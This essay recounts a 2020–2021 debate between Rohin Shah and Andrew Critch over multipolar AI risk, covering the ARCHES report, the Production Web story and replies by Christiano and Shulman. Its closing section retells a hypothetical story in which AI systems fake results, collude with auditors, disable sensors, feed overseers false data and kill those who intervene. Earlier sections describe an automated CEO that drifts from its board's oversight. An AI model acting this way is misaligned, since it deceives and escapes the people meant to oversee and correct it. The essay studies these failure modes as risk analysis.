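# Rohin Shah and Andrew Critch on multipolar failure and the ARCHES report

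## The ARCHES report and Shah's summary of it, June 2020

Rohin Shah and Andrew Critch research how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. In 2020 and 2021 they disagreed publicly about where such a catastrophe would most likely come from. Much of the research in their field concerns how to build a single AI system that tries to do what a single person wants. The Future of Life Institute, introducing a podcast episode with Critch, said he thought existential risk was most likely to come from the side effects of many AI systems and their owners competing with one another. Shah and Critch debated whether humanity could die out this way even if every system served its own user faithfully, and how much research the possibility deserves.

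Critch was a research scientist and Shah a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. Shah also ran the Alignment Newsletter, which summarized new research each week and followed most summaries with a short opinion. He started it in 2018 and wrote most of it himself, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* entry, although CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) counted eight active summarizers by September 2019. Shah's *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* (2021) reports 2,443 subscribers, up from 889 after one year, with only about 4% clicking through to anything he linked. Most readers therefore probably read his summary of a long report instead of the report itself.

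The exchange began with a long report, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, in which Critch and Krueger (2020) examined how 29 lines of technical research might each help or hurt the chances of human survival. David Krueger was then at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. Shah already knew some of the thinking behind the report. The acknowledgements list him among eighteen people with whom Critch had talked about existential risk for at least three hours at a stretch.

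### One user or many, one system or many

On the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Paul Christiano called an AI system intent aligned if it is trying to do what we want it to do. Such a system can still make mistakes. A travel assistant that books the wrong Friday because it misread an email is still intent aligned with the traveller, but one that quietly steers the traveller towards whichever airline pays a commission is misaligned.

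Critch and Krueger preferred to talk about people delegating tasks to AI systems, and they classified cases by the number of people, then the number of systems. A traveller with one booking assistant is a single/single case. A farmer with a fleet of harvesting robots is single/multi, and a town council with one program for all its traffic lights is multi/single. Self-driving cars from rival makers, carrying different passengers through the same junction, are a multi/multi case. Critch and Krueger avoided the word "alignment" here because its meaning is fairly clear with one person and one system, but less so with several systems. It could then mean that each system suits its own user or that all of them together suit everybody, and one can be true without the other.

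Critch and Krueger also did not expect single/single cases to stay that way. Once a powerful system works, outsiders want a share in controlling it, and its creators may fall out over how to use it. Its owners have reason to sell copies, and rival laboratories have reason to reproduce it. Critch and Krueger left open whether people would cope with so many systems and so many people controlling them. They cited the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which banned ozone-destroying chemicals 14 years after scientists discovered the damage, as a reason for hope. As a reason for concern, they cited the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which grew out of competing traders' algorithms. They offered the value judgement that it is wise to work through multi/multi problems in technical detail before the world needs the answers.

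### AI that humanity cannot stop

The central term in ARCHES is prepotence. An AI system or technology is prepotent if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and no group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed to.

Neither condition requires general intelligence. Critch and Krueger name three abilities that might be enough: outperforming the world's scientists and engineers combined, self-copying that uses up resources faster than people can intervene, and manipulating nations into ceding control. They compare an AI with the second ability to a virus, which can destroy a far more intelligent organism just by getting past its immune system. CHAI's *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety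 (ARCHES)"* (2020) therefore described prepotence as weaker than superintelligence and likely to arrive before it. Critch and Krueger also wanted a concept that does not assume an AI behaves roughly like a rational agent. That assumption seemed to them to underlie the philosopher Nick Bostrom's arguments that a superintelligence would probably be unstoppable.

ARCHES defines "misaligned prepotent AI", or MPAI, as prepotent AI whose deployment would bring about conditions in which the human species cannot survive. This differs from Christiano's use of "misaligned" because it depends on the outcome, whatever the system's aims. A collection of systems could therefore be an MPAI even if it were faithful to every one of its users. A prepotent system with aims that nobody chose is not an MPAI if humans can survive the conditions it creates.

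Critch and Krueger point to two weaknesses in the definition. They leave open what it means for a system to "bring about" the fatal conditions, for instance when system A builds system B and B does the damage. They also set aside cases in which people could prevent their extinction at every point but never do. That omission is awkward for a report about coordination failures, since one of the most familiar kinds is people failing to act together against something they could still stop.

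### How it could happen

ARCHES uses a series of questions about the developers to divide MPAI deployment into five types. If no one team was mainly responsible, the type is uncoordinated development. In Critch and Krueger's example, one group runs an online machine-learning system that lacks some key cognitive ability, a second group releases an open-source algorithm, and the first group's system learns from the algorithm and becomes prepotent. They call the build-up of such ingredients "AI pollution" and compare it to carbon emissions, where each country follows its own economic incentives regardless of the combined effect.

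The other four types each centre on a single team. In one, the team fails to recognise that its technology is or will become prepotent. In another, it recognises this but misses the misalignment. In a third, it understands both but loses control of the release, through an accident, a theft or the system's own actions. In the last, it releases the technology deliberately, from indifference, malice or confusion. Only one of the five types involves many developers at once, so ARCHES covers more than multi-agent danger.

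Behind these five stand four hazardous social conditions that make them likelier:

- races in which competing teams skimp on safety;
- AI displacing people from the economy;
- enfeeblement, as people who lean on AI grow weaker in mind or body;
- damage to public discussion of the risk itself, through false alarms, party politics, secrecy or the whiff of science fiction.

Displacement is the scenario closest to what Critch later emphasized. Critch and Krueger imagine autonomous corporations, which idealists might set up to make finance or manufacturing more efficient or transparent. Such firms spread into mining, oil drilling and forestry, until some combination of them can sustain and expand an economy without people. Humans then have nothing to trade and no leverage. The machine economy as a whole is prepotent, though no one in particular decided to deploy it, and its waste and resource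 consumption threaten human life by default. Critch's 2021 Production Web story grew from much the same idea.

### The research directions

Critch and Krueger sorted the 29 research directions by the number of people involved, the number of AI systems involved, and the human ability concerned: comprehension, instruction or control. Comprehension is understanding how a system works and what it will do. Instruction is conveying what it should do. Control is keeping or regaining command when the other two fail. Similarly, a chief executive needs some idea of how an employee works, a way to explain what she wants, and the power to revoke his building pass.

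Twelve directions fall under single/single, eight under single/multi, five under multi/single and four under multi/multi. These counts exaggerate the tilt toward the simpler cases, because a direction useful in several categories is listed under the earliest one. Critch and Krueger expected insights from the simpler cases to help with the harder ones. But they warned that a breakthrough in single/single delegation might put many powerful systems into the world, each serving a different person, before anyone understood how those systems would interact. They declined in the preface to rank the directions.

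Direction 29, "human-compatible equilibria", is an example of the multi/multi work. It begins with Alice, who runs a small business and writes a blog to attract clients. Her competitors hire specialist firms to push their pages up Google's search rankings, so she hires one too, at first for the layout. When she falls behind, she hands over the headlines as well. In the end the firm writes every post, in imitation of more successful companies, and Alice has replaced herself. Nobody disobeyed her at any stage, and competition made each step worth taking.

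The technical question is when a person's role is safe from this. Critch and Krueger borrow the concept of program equilibrium from game theory. Two players each submit a computer program, and the programs interact to determine the players' payoffs. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player, after seeing the other's program, would gain by replacing their own. This differs from the more usual Nash equilibrium, in which players consider changing their strategies rather than replacing whole agents. Let H be a human, Q an AI system, and P a program that models the human. The triple (H, P, Q) is a human-compatible equilibrium if P and Q are in program equilibrium and P's play against Q predicts very well how H would play against Q.

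Such equilibria may be scarce. People are slow and may make worse decisions than software, and they are harder to trust because their minds can't be inspected the way a program's code can. A game that rewards only players who can prove they are human would be a trivial example. More hopefully, Critch had shown in 2019 that programs able to read each other's source code can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma by proving theorems about what the other will do. In that game, each side does better by betraying the other. ARCHES proposes trying something similar with probabilistic models of people as the next step. Like the others, the entry ends with possible harms. The same knowledge could help someone build populations of AI systems that interact very stably with one another but badly with humans.

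### The human fragility argument

Critch and Krueger argue that prepotent AI, which by definition alters the Earth on a global scale and which nobody can halt, would probably kill everyone if nobody had tried to make it safe. People need oxygen, liquid water, complex food, and temperature, pressure and radiation within narrow limits, whereas machines can already operate under the ocean, in space and on Mars. Any particular route to extinction is unlikely, but there are many conditions to violate, violating one is enough, and changes compound over time. Most future states of the Earth would therefore be fatal to humans, just as an arbitrarily generated planet would probably be uninhabitable.

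The weak step in the argument is the inference from "most possible states" to "the likely state". It holds for a system drawn at random, but engineers do not build systems at random. Critch and Krueger recognize this. They describe the danger as a question about the distribution from which the technology comes, which depends on how much coordinated effort people put into safety, and they do not claim to know how much would be enough.

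Shah put the conclusion more firmly in his summary, in issue 103 of the Alignment Newsletter. He wrote that extinction is the default outcome and that only a system designed to preserve human existence with very high precision avoids it. He loved the directness of the report's abstract and introduction, and he liked its single/multi analysis. He also liked that it separated reducing existential risk from building "provably beneficial" AI, since only the latter requires defining "beneficial".

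Shah left out the 29 directions. In a comment on the forum post *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, he explained that they would have made the summary too long and that he thought the introduction and categories mattered more. He was happy with the list overall, though a few suggestions did not seem particularly useful to him. He included the point that simpler cases yield insights for multi/multi ones, but left out the warning that single/single success, deployed early, could make the multi/multi situation worse. This second omission is less visible but matters more for what followed.

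Shah objected to the fragility argument as applied to generally intelligent agents. On one reading, keeping humans alive is hard because maintaining so many conditions takes a great deal of knowledge and control. A generally intelligent AI would already have both. Shah observed that people make large changes to the environment but could still easily preserve deer habitats if they wanted to. The outcome therefore depends on the aims such an AI is likely to have, and Shah thought that if we build systems that try to do what humanity wants, "we're probably fine".

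This seems right, and is close to what Critch and Krueger had said about distributions, but it does not cover narrow prepotent AI. A system that overwhelms people by replicating quickly, like the virus, could do so without any information about what keeps them alive. The comparison with deer is also questionable, because people who can spare a habitat may not do so, and ARCHES uses animals' helplessness against human industry to illustrate prepotence.

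Shah then considered the case where many AI systems each do what their users want, but the users are in conflict. He wrote that "the overall system seems more 'random' in its goals", and so is more likely to end in the default outcome of extinction. Every system in this scenario is intent aligned with its user, so if extinction still becomes more likely, intent alignment in each system is not sufficient for survival. Shah had granted this part of Critch's position before the argument properly began.

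It is less clear how much more he had granted. Conflict between users makes the joint outcome erratic only in the things they are in conflict about. Two companies' systems may fight over market share, but the owners of both companies want to survive. Conflict between users would lead to extinction only with a further premise. It could be the one in the carbon comparison, where each party gains from its own small contribution to a harm that falls on everyone, or it could be that some users would risk everyone's survival to beat a rival. Shah supplied neither in the newsletter. And if the systems are generally intelligent, they can presumably warn their users, who would then have to agree to stop the disaster. ARCHES, which discussed both the Montreal Protocol and the flash crash, had left open whether they would.

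Whether this is a separate kind of failure also depends on what counts as one system. Critch and Krueger define an "AI system" as any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether or not they cooperate. If all the assistants together count as one system, that system is misaligned with humanity, and the problem looks like the old alignment problem on a larger scale. Shah's phrase "overall system" suggests this reading. If they are counted separately, each is aligned and the problem lies between their owners. Either way, making each assistant more faithful to its own user would not by itself remove the conflict. Shah gave no figure in June for how likely such a world was, but he took up that question in the autumn.

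## How much weight each gave to intent alignment and to multi-agent risk, autumn 2020

Critch explained his priorities at length in a Future of Life Institute podcast episode released on 15 September 2020. He agreed that getting one AI system to serve one person matters, since people will delegate a great deal to such systems. But he expected companies to pay for that work, because a firm whose product misreads its customers or breaks down when conditions change has a strong commercial reason to fix it. Nobody has the same reason to prevent harm that arises from interactions among many firms' systems.

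Critch's example, as Shah retold it in the Alignment Newsletter, was a patient who receives a huge medical bill because nobody filled out the authorization forms. The patient could have checked, and the doctor's office could have sent the right forms or mentioned that the authorization had never come through. Because everyone is a little to blame, nobody is responsible for preventing the next such bill. Critch thought that such problems would stay neglected and that researchers would therefore do more good by working on them.

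The example of the surprise bill shows how responsibility gets lost, but the bill hurts one patient, who has little power over the clinic or the insurer. Extinction would also kill the people who run the companies and the governments, and they have the power and a motive to prevent it. Much of the disagreement that autumn was about whether that motive would be enough.

For someone equally drawn to several fields, Critch recommended work on delegation by many stakeholders first, then transparency, then robustness. He ranked transparency second because it was not yet profitable but probably soon would be. He thought this ranking mattered far less than finding work that is relevant to existential safety and enjoyable to think about. He also rejected the idea that one group could escape the multi/multi problem by building a powerful AI and taking over the world, because many people would resist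 such a concentration of power and it would create a single point of failure.

### Shah's four factors

Shah replied in the same issue of the newsletter with advice for readers with technical computer-science skills who were choosing between the two areas. He considered importance, neglectedness, tractability and personal fit, a standard checklist in effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. He had little general advice about personal fit.

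On importance, Shah put the chance of an existential catastrophe through failed intent alignment at 10%, "absent intervention from longtermists". Longtermists give great weight to how present choices affect the far future, and Allan Dafoe's essay on AI governance for the Future of Humanity Institute describes them as especially concerned with existential risks, meaning extinction or any other destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Shah's 10% therefore applies to a world in which companies and ordinary researchers still work on alignment but nobody does so for the sake of the far future. He had heard estimates from below 1% to 80%. Most of those, he noted, were forecasts for the actual world, where longtermists do intervene, so they aren't directly comparable with his.

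Shah was inclined to give structural risks a similar figure, drawing on Dafoe as well as Critch. Dafoe's examples were nuclear instability, geopolitical turbulence, authoritarianism and the erosion of human values through competition. Shah knew this put him at odds with Critch, who thought effects unique to multi/multi settings were far more likely than anything else to cause extinction. Shah was less persuaded because governments, regulators and national security agencies would already be trying to prevent such effects, especially any that could plausibly kill everyone.

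Shah's and Critch's estimates also covered different outcomes. Critch counted only literal extinction, because it is easier to tell whether it has happened, while Shah would also count a permanent worldwide dictatorship. Shah's estimate for extinction alone through multi-agent effects must therefore have been somewhat lower than his figure for all structural risks, and further from Critch's view than the word "similar" suggests.

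Shah thought effective altruists were putting a tenth to a hundredth as much effort into governance and multi-agent problems as into intent alignment. He thought the gap was even wider among people with technical skills.

Shah expected a unit of work to go further on intent alignment than on structural risks, because intent alignment was a single technical problem with much less uncertainty about what it involved. Dafoe had argued that AI governance needs something like a metropolis connecting computer scientists with social scientists and policymakers, because each structural risk calls for different knowledge. Nuclear stability depends on such things as how well AI can read satellite images, and authoritarianism on surveillance and the displacement of workers. Shah inferred that addressing all these risks would take a great deal of work. But he acknowledged that it may be easier to train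 respected experts in a policy field than to make progress on a hard technical problem that mostly lies in the future.

Shah also suspected that Critch was too optimistic about technical solutions to multi-agent problems. He wrote that humanity had dealt with such problems in the past through governance and regulation, without relying much on technical research. The Montreal Protocol is at least a partial counterexample, since governments acted only because scientists had found that certain chemicals were damaging the ozone layer.

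Shah ended up "pretty uncertain" which area he would recommend to someone with technical skills who was equally suited to both. He was much more inclined to send generalists into AI governance, and Critch agreed.

### What the numbers imply

Shah did not combine his factors into a single figure. As an illustration, a common model of diminishing returns assumes that each doubling of the effort on a problem removes the same amount of risk. The value of one more person is then proportional to the risk that a doubling removes, divided by the number of people already working on the problem. If intent alignment has 10 to 100 times as many people as multi-agent risk, a doubling must remove 10 to 100 times as much risk in intent alignment for one more person to do as much good there.

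This requirement is hard to meet. If doubling the work on multi-agent risk removed a tenth of a percentage point of risk, doubling the work on alignment would have to remove between one and ten points, and ten points is all the risk Shah estimated. The requirement is easier to meet if returns diminish more slowly. For example, if progress grows with the square root of effort, alignment needs to be only about 3 to 10 times more tractable.

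On Shah's figures, multi-agent work looks like the better choice for the next researcher unless alignment is at least several times more tractable. He thought alignment was more tractable but never said by how much, so his uncertainty is reasonable. He wrote that a single unit of work "currently" achieves more in alignment, which could mean after allowing for crowding. In that case, equal importance would make alignment the better choice. But he listed neglectedness separately and was still unsure, so he probably meant tractability before allowing for crowding.

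A more serious problem with the count of people is that Shah included only effective altruists. His estimates of importance already allowed for everyone else's work, but returns diminish with all the work on a problem, whoever does it. If diplomats, regulators and competition lawyers have already done the easy parts of preventing multi-agent disasters, an extra effective altruist adds less than the 10- to 100-fold gap implies. The same is true of alignment to the extent that companies are funding it.

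### An objection from inside ARCHES

A commenter under the newsletter who said he had co-written ARCHES disagreed with Critch. This was evidently Krueger, Critch's only co-author. He did not think economic incentives would get single/single delegation solved "well-enough, soon enough". Shah replied that this was exactly where his 10% came from, and that it might also be a significant part of why he focused on intent alignment while Critch focused on multi/multi problems.

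Shah was not especially pessimistic about incentives. He put the chance of existential catastrophe as low as 10%, largely because he expected machine-learning researchers to solve alignment problems properly, rather than patch over them, once there was clear evidence of danger. That risk was still enormous, and enough to justify his own line of work. Critch could agree that incentives were strong and still choose different work if he thought the remaining risk from misalignment was small compared with the risk from many systems interacting.

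Krueger doubted governments as well as markets. He wrote that the institutions Shah was counting on were failing to deal with climate change, and that he did not expect them to keep up with rapid technological progress. Shah conceded that climate change was evidence against his view, but thought it was probably weaker evidence than Krueger believed. He replied that American institutions provide roads, water and electricity, teach children to read, and have avoided nuclear war. He called deepfakes and facial recognition "small potatoes" by comparison.

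Krueger also asked Shah to imagine everyone waking up a million times smarter tomorrow. Shah roughly accepted Krueger's prediction about what would follow but was not persuaded by it, because nearly all his reasons for optimism depended on there being no sudden jump of that size. He added that they did not require progress to stay at its current pace. His confidence in institutions therefore depends on their having some time to react, but neither he nor Krueger said how much they would need.

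### Critch's scores for ten fields

In November 2020 Critch published *Some AI Research Areas and Their Relevance to Existential Safety*, in which he scored ten existing fields. He began by distinguishing alignment with a person or institution from AI existential safety, because he thought people on the alignment forums were treating them as the same goal. He defined AI existential safety as preventing AI from posing risks morally comparable to human extinction or worse, which is somewhat wider than the definition in ARCHES. He said about half his motivation for writing the post was concern that progress on alignment would not be enough for existential safety.

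Critch thought alignment researchers were repeating a mistake made by people who worked on making AI more capable. Those people had long seen their work as a stepping stone to safe and useful products, and had thought too little about safety itself. Alignment researchers now saw single/single work as a stepping stone to safety for society as a whole. Critch recalled hearing Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, speak about deep learning in 2011. Some months later, Critch concluded that deep learning would take off and create a need for alignment work that few people yet saw. He now worried about alignment taking off in the same way.

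A calculation in the post shows why he cared so much about totals. If AI systems perform some operation a million times and any one instance could set off a catastrophe, being even 55% sure that none will requires being about 99.99994% sure of each. The calculation assumes the instances are independent, though copies of the same program would tend to fail together. Even so, a level of safety that would satisfy any single user can be far too low for a whole society.

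Critch called his scores entirely subjective. Those for helpfulness and neglect were:

| Field | What it studies | Helpfulness to existential safety (out of 10) | Neglect in 2020 (out of 10) | Neglect expected in 2030 (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Keeping systems reliable when conditions change | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | Inferring what people want in a form that can guide an AI | 1 | 1 | 0 |
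| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Training several AI agents that interact | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Agent foundations | The mathematics of agents and their decisions | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Side-effect minimization | Avoiding unintended effects of a task | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | How people and machines deal with each other | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Fairness | Making automated decisions fair | 6 | 3 | 2 |
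| Computational social choice | Algorithms for group decisions | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability | Making a system's reasoning understandable to people | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | Holding AI systems and their makers answerable | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch gave multi-agent reinforcement learning a low score, despite his worry about multi-agent risk, because he expected companies to use the research mainly to deploy fleets of fast-interacting machines. Research on getting separately trained agents to cooperate might prevent destructive conflicts, but it might also help machines cooperate in ways that leave people out. He also scored preference learning low because he expected it to be used mainly to sell products and advertisements.

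Critch valued interpretability most for helping institutions understand each other. Companies and governments that rely heavily on AI could become opaque to one another, making it harder for them to cooperate.

Critch argued for computational social choice because he expected, as in ARCHES, that powerful AI serving individual users would spread widely. He thought society would then become more complicated and harder to understand, and events would move too quickly for people to monitor, so algorithms would have to help govern other algorithms. He called it a "terrible idea" to leave the design of that arrangement to future AI systems, because people would no longer be able to check whether the answers were reasonable.

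### How research could help governments

Critch thought technical research helps existential safety mainly by preparing for what he called governance demands, meaning social and political pressure for AI to have or avoid certain effects on society. For example, people might demand that AI be fair or that it not cause human extinction. Lawmakers rarely require something that looks impossible, and companies can more easily call a demand unreasonable when the necessary technique is ten years away than when it is one year away or already exists. Computer scientists can therefore make a demand more likely to become law or a professional standard by anticipating it and starting to publish honest solutions early.

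A commenter who had worked for a medical equipment company doubted that a lack of technology was holding back oversight. Regulators already require such companies to document how they develop and test their products, including those that contain AI, and can keep a product off the market if the process isn't good enough. They could apply the same rules to makers of other powerful AI systems without any new research. This supports Shah's view that governance has not needed much technical help, at least when regulators want records and audits. The support is weaker when they want an AI system to behave in a way that nobody yet knows how to achieve.

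### Reliability and the date of deployment

Critch considered alignment insufficient for existential safety. He also wrote that contributions to alignment research were generally unhelpful to existential safety, apart from what they taught the researcher, because they speed up the deployment of powerful systems and leave less time to negotiate international treaties. He thought the same of robustness research.

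Paul Christiano questioned the model behind this claim. Critch seemed to assume that companies release a product once its reliability reaches a fixed level, so better research would lead to an earlier release but not a more reliable product. Christiano thought companies weigh several qualities together. For example, a firm might release a product once its scores for reliability and speed add up to 10. If reliability becomes easier to achieve, the firm might release a product that scores 7 for reliability and 3 for speed instead of 5 on each, and the public gets a safer product.

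Critch confirmed that he held the view Christiano had attributed to him. He replied that reliability dominates real deployment decisions so much that it was roughly correct to treat it as the only factor. Neither man offered data. Critch's model seems most plausible where a law or an industry standard fixes the level of reliability, and Christiano's where developers set it themselves.

But even if Critch is right, governments could raise the fixed level. By his own account, they are more likely to do so when researchers have shown that a higher level is achievable, and robustness and alignment research could help show that.

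Shah made a similar argument in a comment under the post. He wrote that most governance demands will require companies to make their AI systems satisfy some property that is easy to name but hard to define, such as fairness. A natural way to meet such a demand, he argued, is to work out which behaviours have the property, train the system to produce them, and use robustness research to keep it doing so in new situations. He expected this approach to work within a decade for demands such as that language systems almost never deceive people into thinking they are human. Shah called the training step the specification problem and thought most of the preference-learning papers Critch had listed were really about it. He was less excited about one paper on the list that wasn't about specification, which he had written with three colleagues.

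This is a good objection to a score of 1 out of 10. Critch could still say that companies will do the work anyway, but that concerns neglect, which he scored separately.

Christiano objected more broadly that if developers can better control what their systems are trying to do, those systems are less likely to competently do things that nobody wants. Critch replied the following spring that giving everyone a more faithful assistant increases each person's power to act but doesn't make society healthier, and might only speed society towards a destructive outcome. He wanted systems designed from the start to fit into society, with features such as transparency and visible fairness.

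In the opinion he drafted for the newsletter, Shah called the post a good exploration of technical approaches to governance and broadly agreed with it as such, but he did not think these approaches were the best way to improve existential safety. He thought he and Critch disagreed mainly about the relative size of the risks. Critch seemed to believe that existing incentives would mostly take care of preference learning and robustness, while governance would be much harder. Shah disagreed with at least that ranking. He allowed that they might agree about the incentives, since his own 10% estimate already assumed strong ones. In that case they differed mainly over whether governance would cope by default, and Shah was "a lot more optimistic" that it would.

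Shah could cite institutions that had coped with serious dangers before. Critch had forecast a world changing too fast for such institutions to cope, but he had not yet described in detail how this would lead to extinction. Christiano asked him which multi/multi risks worried him most and could be reduced by technical research, and other readers also asked for concrete examples.

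## The Production Web story and whether it describes a separate kind of failure, spring 2021

On 31 March 2021 Critch responded to the requests for examples with *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a set of stories in which AI leads to human extinction but no single person, company or machine is the cause. He wanted readers to notice the RAAPs, which are processes that tend towards the same outcome whichever agents carry out the steps, and asked them not to dwell on how fast each story runs.

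Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler hurries to rejoin them, so the process is robust. The people in front choose the route and the people behind follow, but they can swap places without changing where everyone eats, so the process is also agent-agnostic. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to talk the whole group out of going. Similarly, Critch thought that aligning or shutting down one company's AI system might not stop a dangerous process, and might even be harder than changing the conditions under which all the companies compete.

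### From management software to extinction

The Production Web begins with a new algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build management assistant software that analyzes a firm's cash flow and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them. It soon replaces managers at every level, including some chief executives, and firms that don't make this change fall behind their competitors.

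The most automated firms close deals fastest, and they trade more and more with one another in materials, property, construction and utilities. Together with robotic manufacturers that can build almost anything, they form a web that needs nothing from companies outside it. One of the companies develops software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, machines replace the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

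Each company now roughly maximizes production in its own industry, though its true objectives are encoded in large, opaque networks trained during the early boom. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Antitrust lawyers have no case because goods are very cheap and they would have to show harm to consumers. Even board members cannot tell whether their companies are serving people or appeasing them. By the time everyone is sure that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, no one can stop the factories, which are well defended and supply people's basic needs. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out because the machines don't need them.

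Critch labelled this version 1a. In version 1b, the first product is a coding assistant, so engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In version 1c, the banks automate themselves and keep the companies' business, and regulators demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and how that spending benefits society. Some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries either follow or lose influence. Some people ask their governments to shut the web down, but the governments could only do that by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. All three versions move from human control to automation and end in human extinction.

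Critch attributed the shared ending to competitive pressure, which he described as a control loop. A thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees whether the cold comes through a door or a window. Similarly, competition rewards faster production and eliminates slower production, whichever job is automated first and whether banks adapt or disappear. In Critch's view, someone who identifies the loop can predict that machines will tend to replace people, or try to prevent it, without knowing the details of how it would happen.

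The three versions illustrate a RAAP, but they are not evidence that competition is one, because Critch wrote them all to end the same way. One reader objected that Critch had assumed a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can turn against automation. In Version 1c, Critch does address regulation, one obvious way to avoid that ending, by having countries compete for business.

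Critch thought explanations in terms of RAAPs and in terms of agents were compatible, like biology and chemistry as accounts of the human body. Someone who attributes the extinction to many agents, each playing a significant part, might try to give every agent a strong preference against marginalizing or killing people, while someone who attributes it to competition might try to reduce the pressure to produce and introduce more cooperative ways of doing business. Critch considered both kinds of intervention valuable and "arguably necessary".

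### Are the companies misaligned?

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected in the comments that the story's management assistants were simply not aligned with their users. She accepted that systems faithful to different users could end up in a tragedy of the commons, where each does what is best for its own user and all the users lose, but she did not see this in the story. Christiano had the same reaction and asked why a company aligned with its shareholders would maximize production. He argued that a faithful company would also automate and produce efficiently, but would hand the proceeds to its owners when they asked. If oxygen was running out, it would work as hard to secure oxygen for them as other machines worked to secure electricity. A faithful chief executive would surely tell the board where things were heading.

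Critch replied that Christiano was treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks, while he saw it as a matter of degree. Small shortfalls compound, as in his November calculation about a million operations. Multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

Critch then described how a well-aligned company might drift. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly, and the board corrects its course. These check-ins slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to act without them. It may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but none manages to negotiate an agreement. He called this a bargaining failure and admitted he should have used the term in the story.

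Christiano answered that such a system was a central example of what alignment research is meant to prevent. He considered a system misaligned if it keeps the board happy from day to day while drifting further from what the board really wants, or if it behaves well only when someone can check, while understanding that its actions will lead to its owners' deaths.

Christiano seems right about the story as Critch wrote it. A chief executive that foresees the board's death, says so and is overruled might still be intent aligned, but Critch's executive warns only of a looser fit with the board's wishes. Another commenter suggested that the answer depends on how much work a check-in takes. A system that a small team can correct in a couple of days was only slightly misaligned to begin with, but Christiano's description fits better if correcting the system takes a large share of the effort that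 went into training it.

Christiano also thought the story conflicted with Critch's reason for steering new researchers away from alignment, which was that companies would pay for it anyway. In the story, companies try to align their systems and fail, and their owners can no longer collect any profits. Critch replied that companies would make systems reliable enough to give each owner a competitive advantage, but not reliable enough for people to survive in a world full of them. This reply makes his position consistent, but it also gives outsiders a reason to work on the alignment that companies will not pay for. Krueger had made nearly the same point in the autumn.

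### How quickly would careless companies win?

Critch and Christiano also disagreed about how much a company loses by caring for people. Critch thought that those who wanted only more resources would outcompete those who also wanted, say, good relationships with their children. Christiano thought this would happen very slowly. He estimated that someone who saves 95% when the average is 99% would lose about half their share of the world while the economy grew 10,000-fold.

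Christiano did not state his model. A simple one assumes that everyone earns the same return on wealth and reinvests a fixed fraction of that income. If the economy grows by a factor G, a person who saves a fraction s while the average is S ends up with G^(s/S − 1) times their original share. For Christiano's numbers this is 10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1), or about 0.69, so the share falls by a little under a third. The economy would have to grow nearly 30-million-fold to halve it, so on this model his point is stronger than he claimed.

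But the result depends on equal returns. If protecting people halved a company's rate of growth, its share would fall to a hundredth of what it had been over the same 10,000-fold expansion. Christiano thought preserving human values would require very little sacrifice unless alignment proved hard. Critch agreed that supporting people would require little sacrifice in the long run, but thought that ignoring them would bring a real advantage early on, which would spread as rivals copied it. He expected the production-minded parts of rival cultures to cooperate with each other better than the cultures themselves did. Christiano asked why an American manufacturer would share its methods with a Chinese one when selling them would pay better. Critch repeated that automated companies would be better at striking deals, but this skill would help any company, so it does not explain why companies indifferent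 to people would gain most.

The researcher Carl Shulman doubted that governments would stand by. The United States, its allies and China control much of the world economy, and they regulate companies and invade small countries for much weaker reasons than imminent extinction. Shulman argued that if leaders' AI advisers did not lie about the danger, the leaders would learn that they were about to die, and there were few enough major powers for them to reach an agreement. Critch asked for a percentage and gave his own estimates. He put the chance of two or more cultures gradually giving up control of their technology until humanity died out at 10% or more this century, and the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3% at most. He had lowered both figures significantly over about three years, because computer scientists had begun to discuss bad outcomes more openly and governments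 were pressing to regulate the industry. But his 10% could include misaligned systems built by several companies, a possibility that Shulman also took seriously. Critch therefore expected many actors to be involved, but his estimates left open whether their systems would be aligned. Shulman thought reasonably good alignment with individual users would remove most of the risk.

### Shah compares two stories

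A week after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). He had written it some months earlier and was reminded to share it by Critch's post, which he called "similar in many ways". Outer alignment means giving a system a training objective that accurately reflects what people want. In the story, which Christiano did not intend as a prediction, alignment is harder, society is more competent, and the outcome is worse than he expected.

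Machine-learning systems take over factories, construction, investment and weapons design. People soon cannot follow what the systems are doing, so they judge them by results, such as the money in their accounts or the safety of their cities in war games. Some systems learn to fake the results. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report fake revenue. People respond by penalizing any fraud they discover later and by adding more auditors, cameras and sensors. This works for years, and most people grow richer and healthier.

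The systems still aim only to make sure nobody ever reports a problem, and they eventually build and run the equipment that would detect one. Finally they disable the sensors, replace the incoming data with data that always looks good, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. For much of the story people could still shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. When a reader asked where the misalignment was, Christiano replied that every machine in the story was misaligned.

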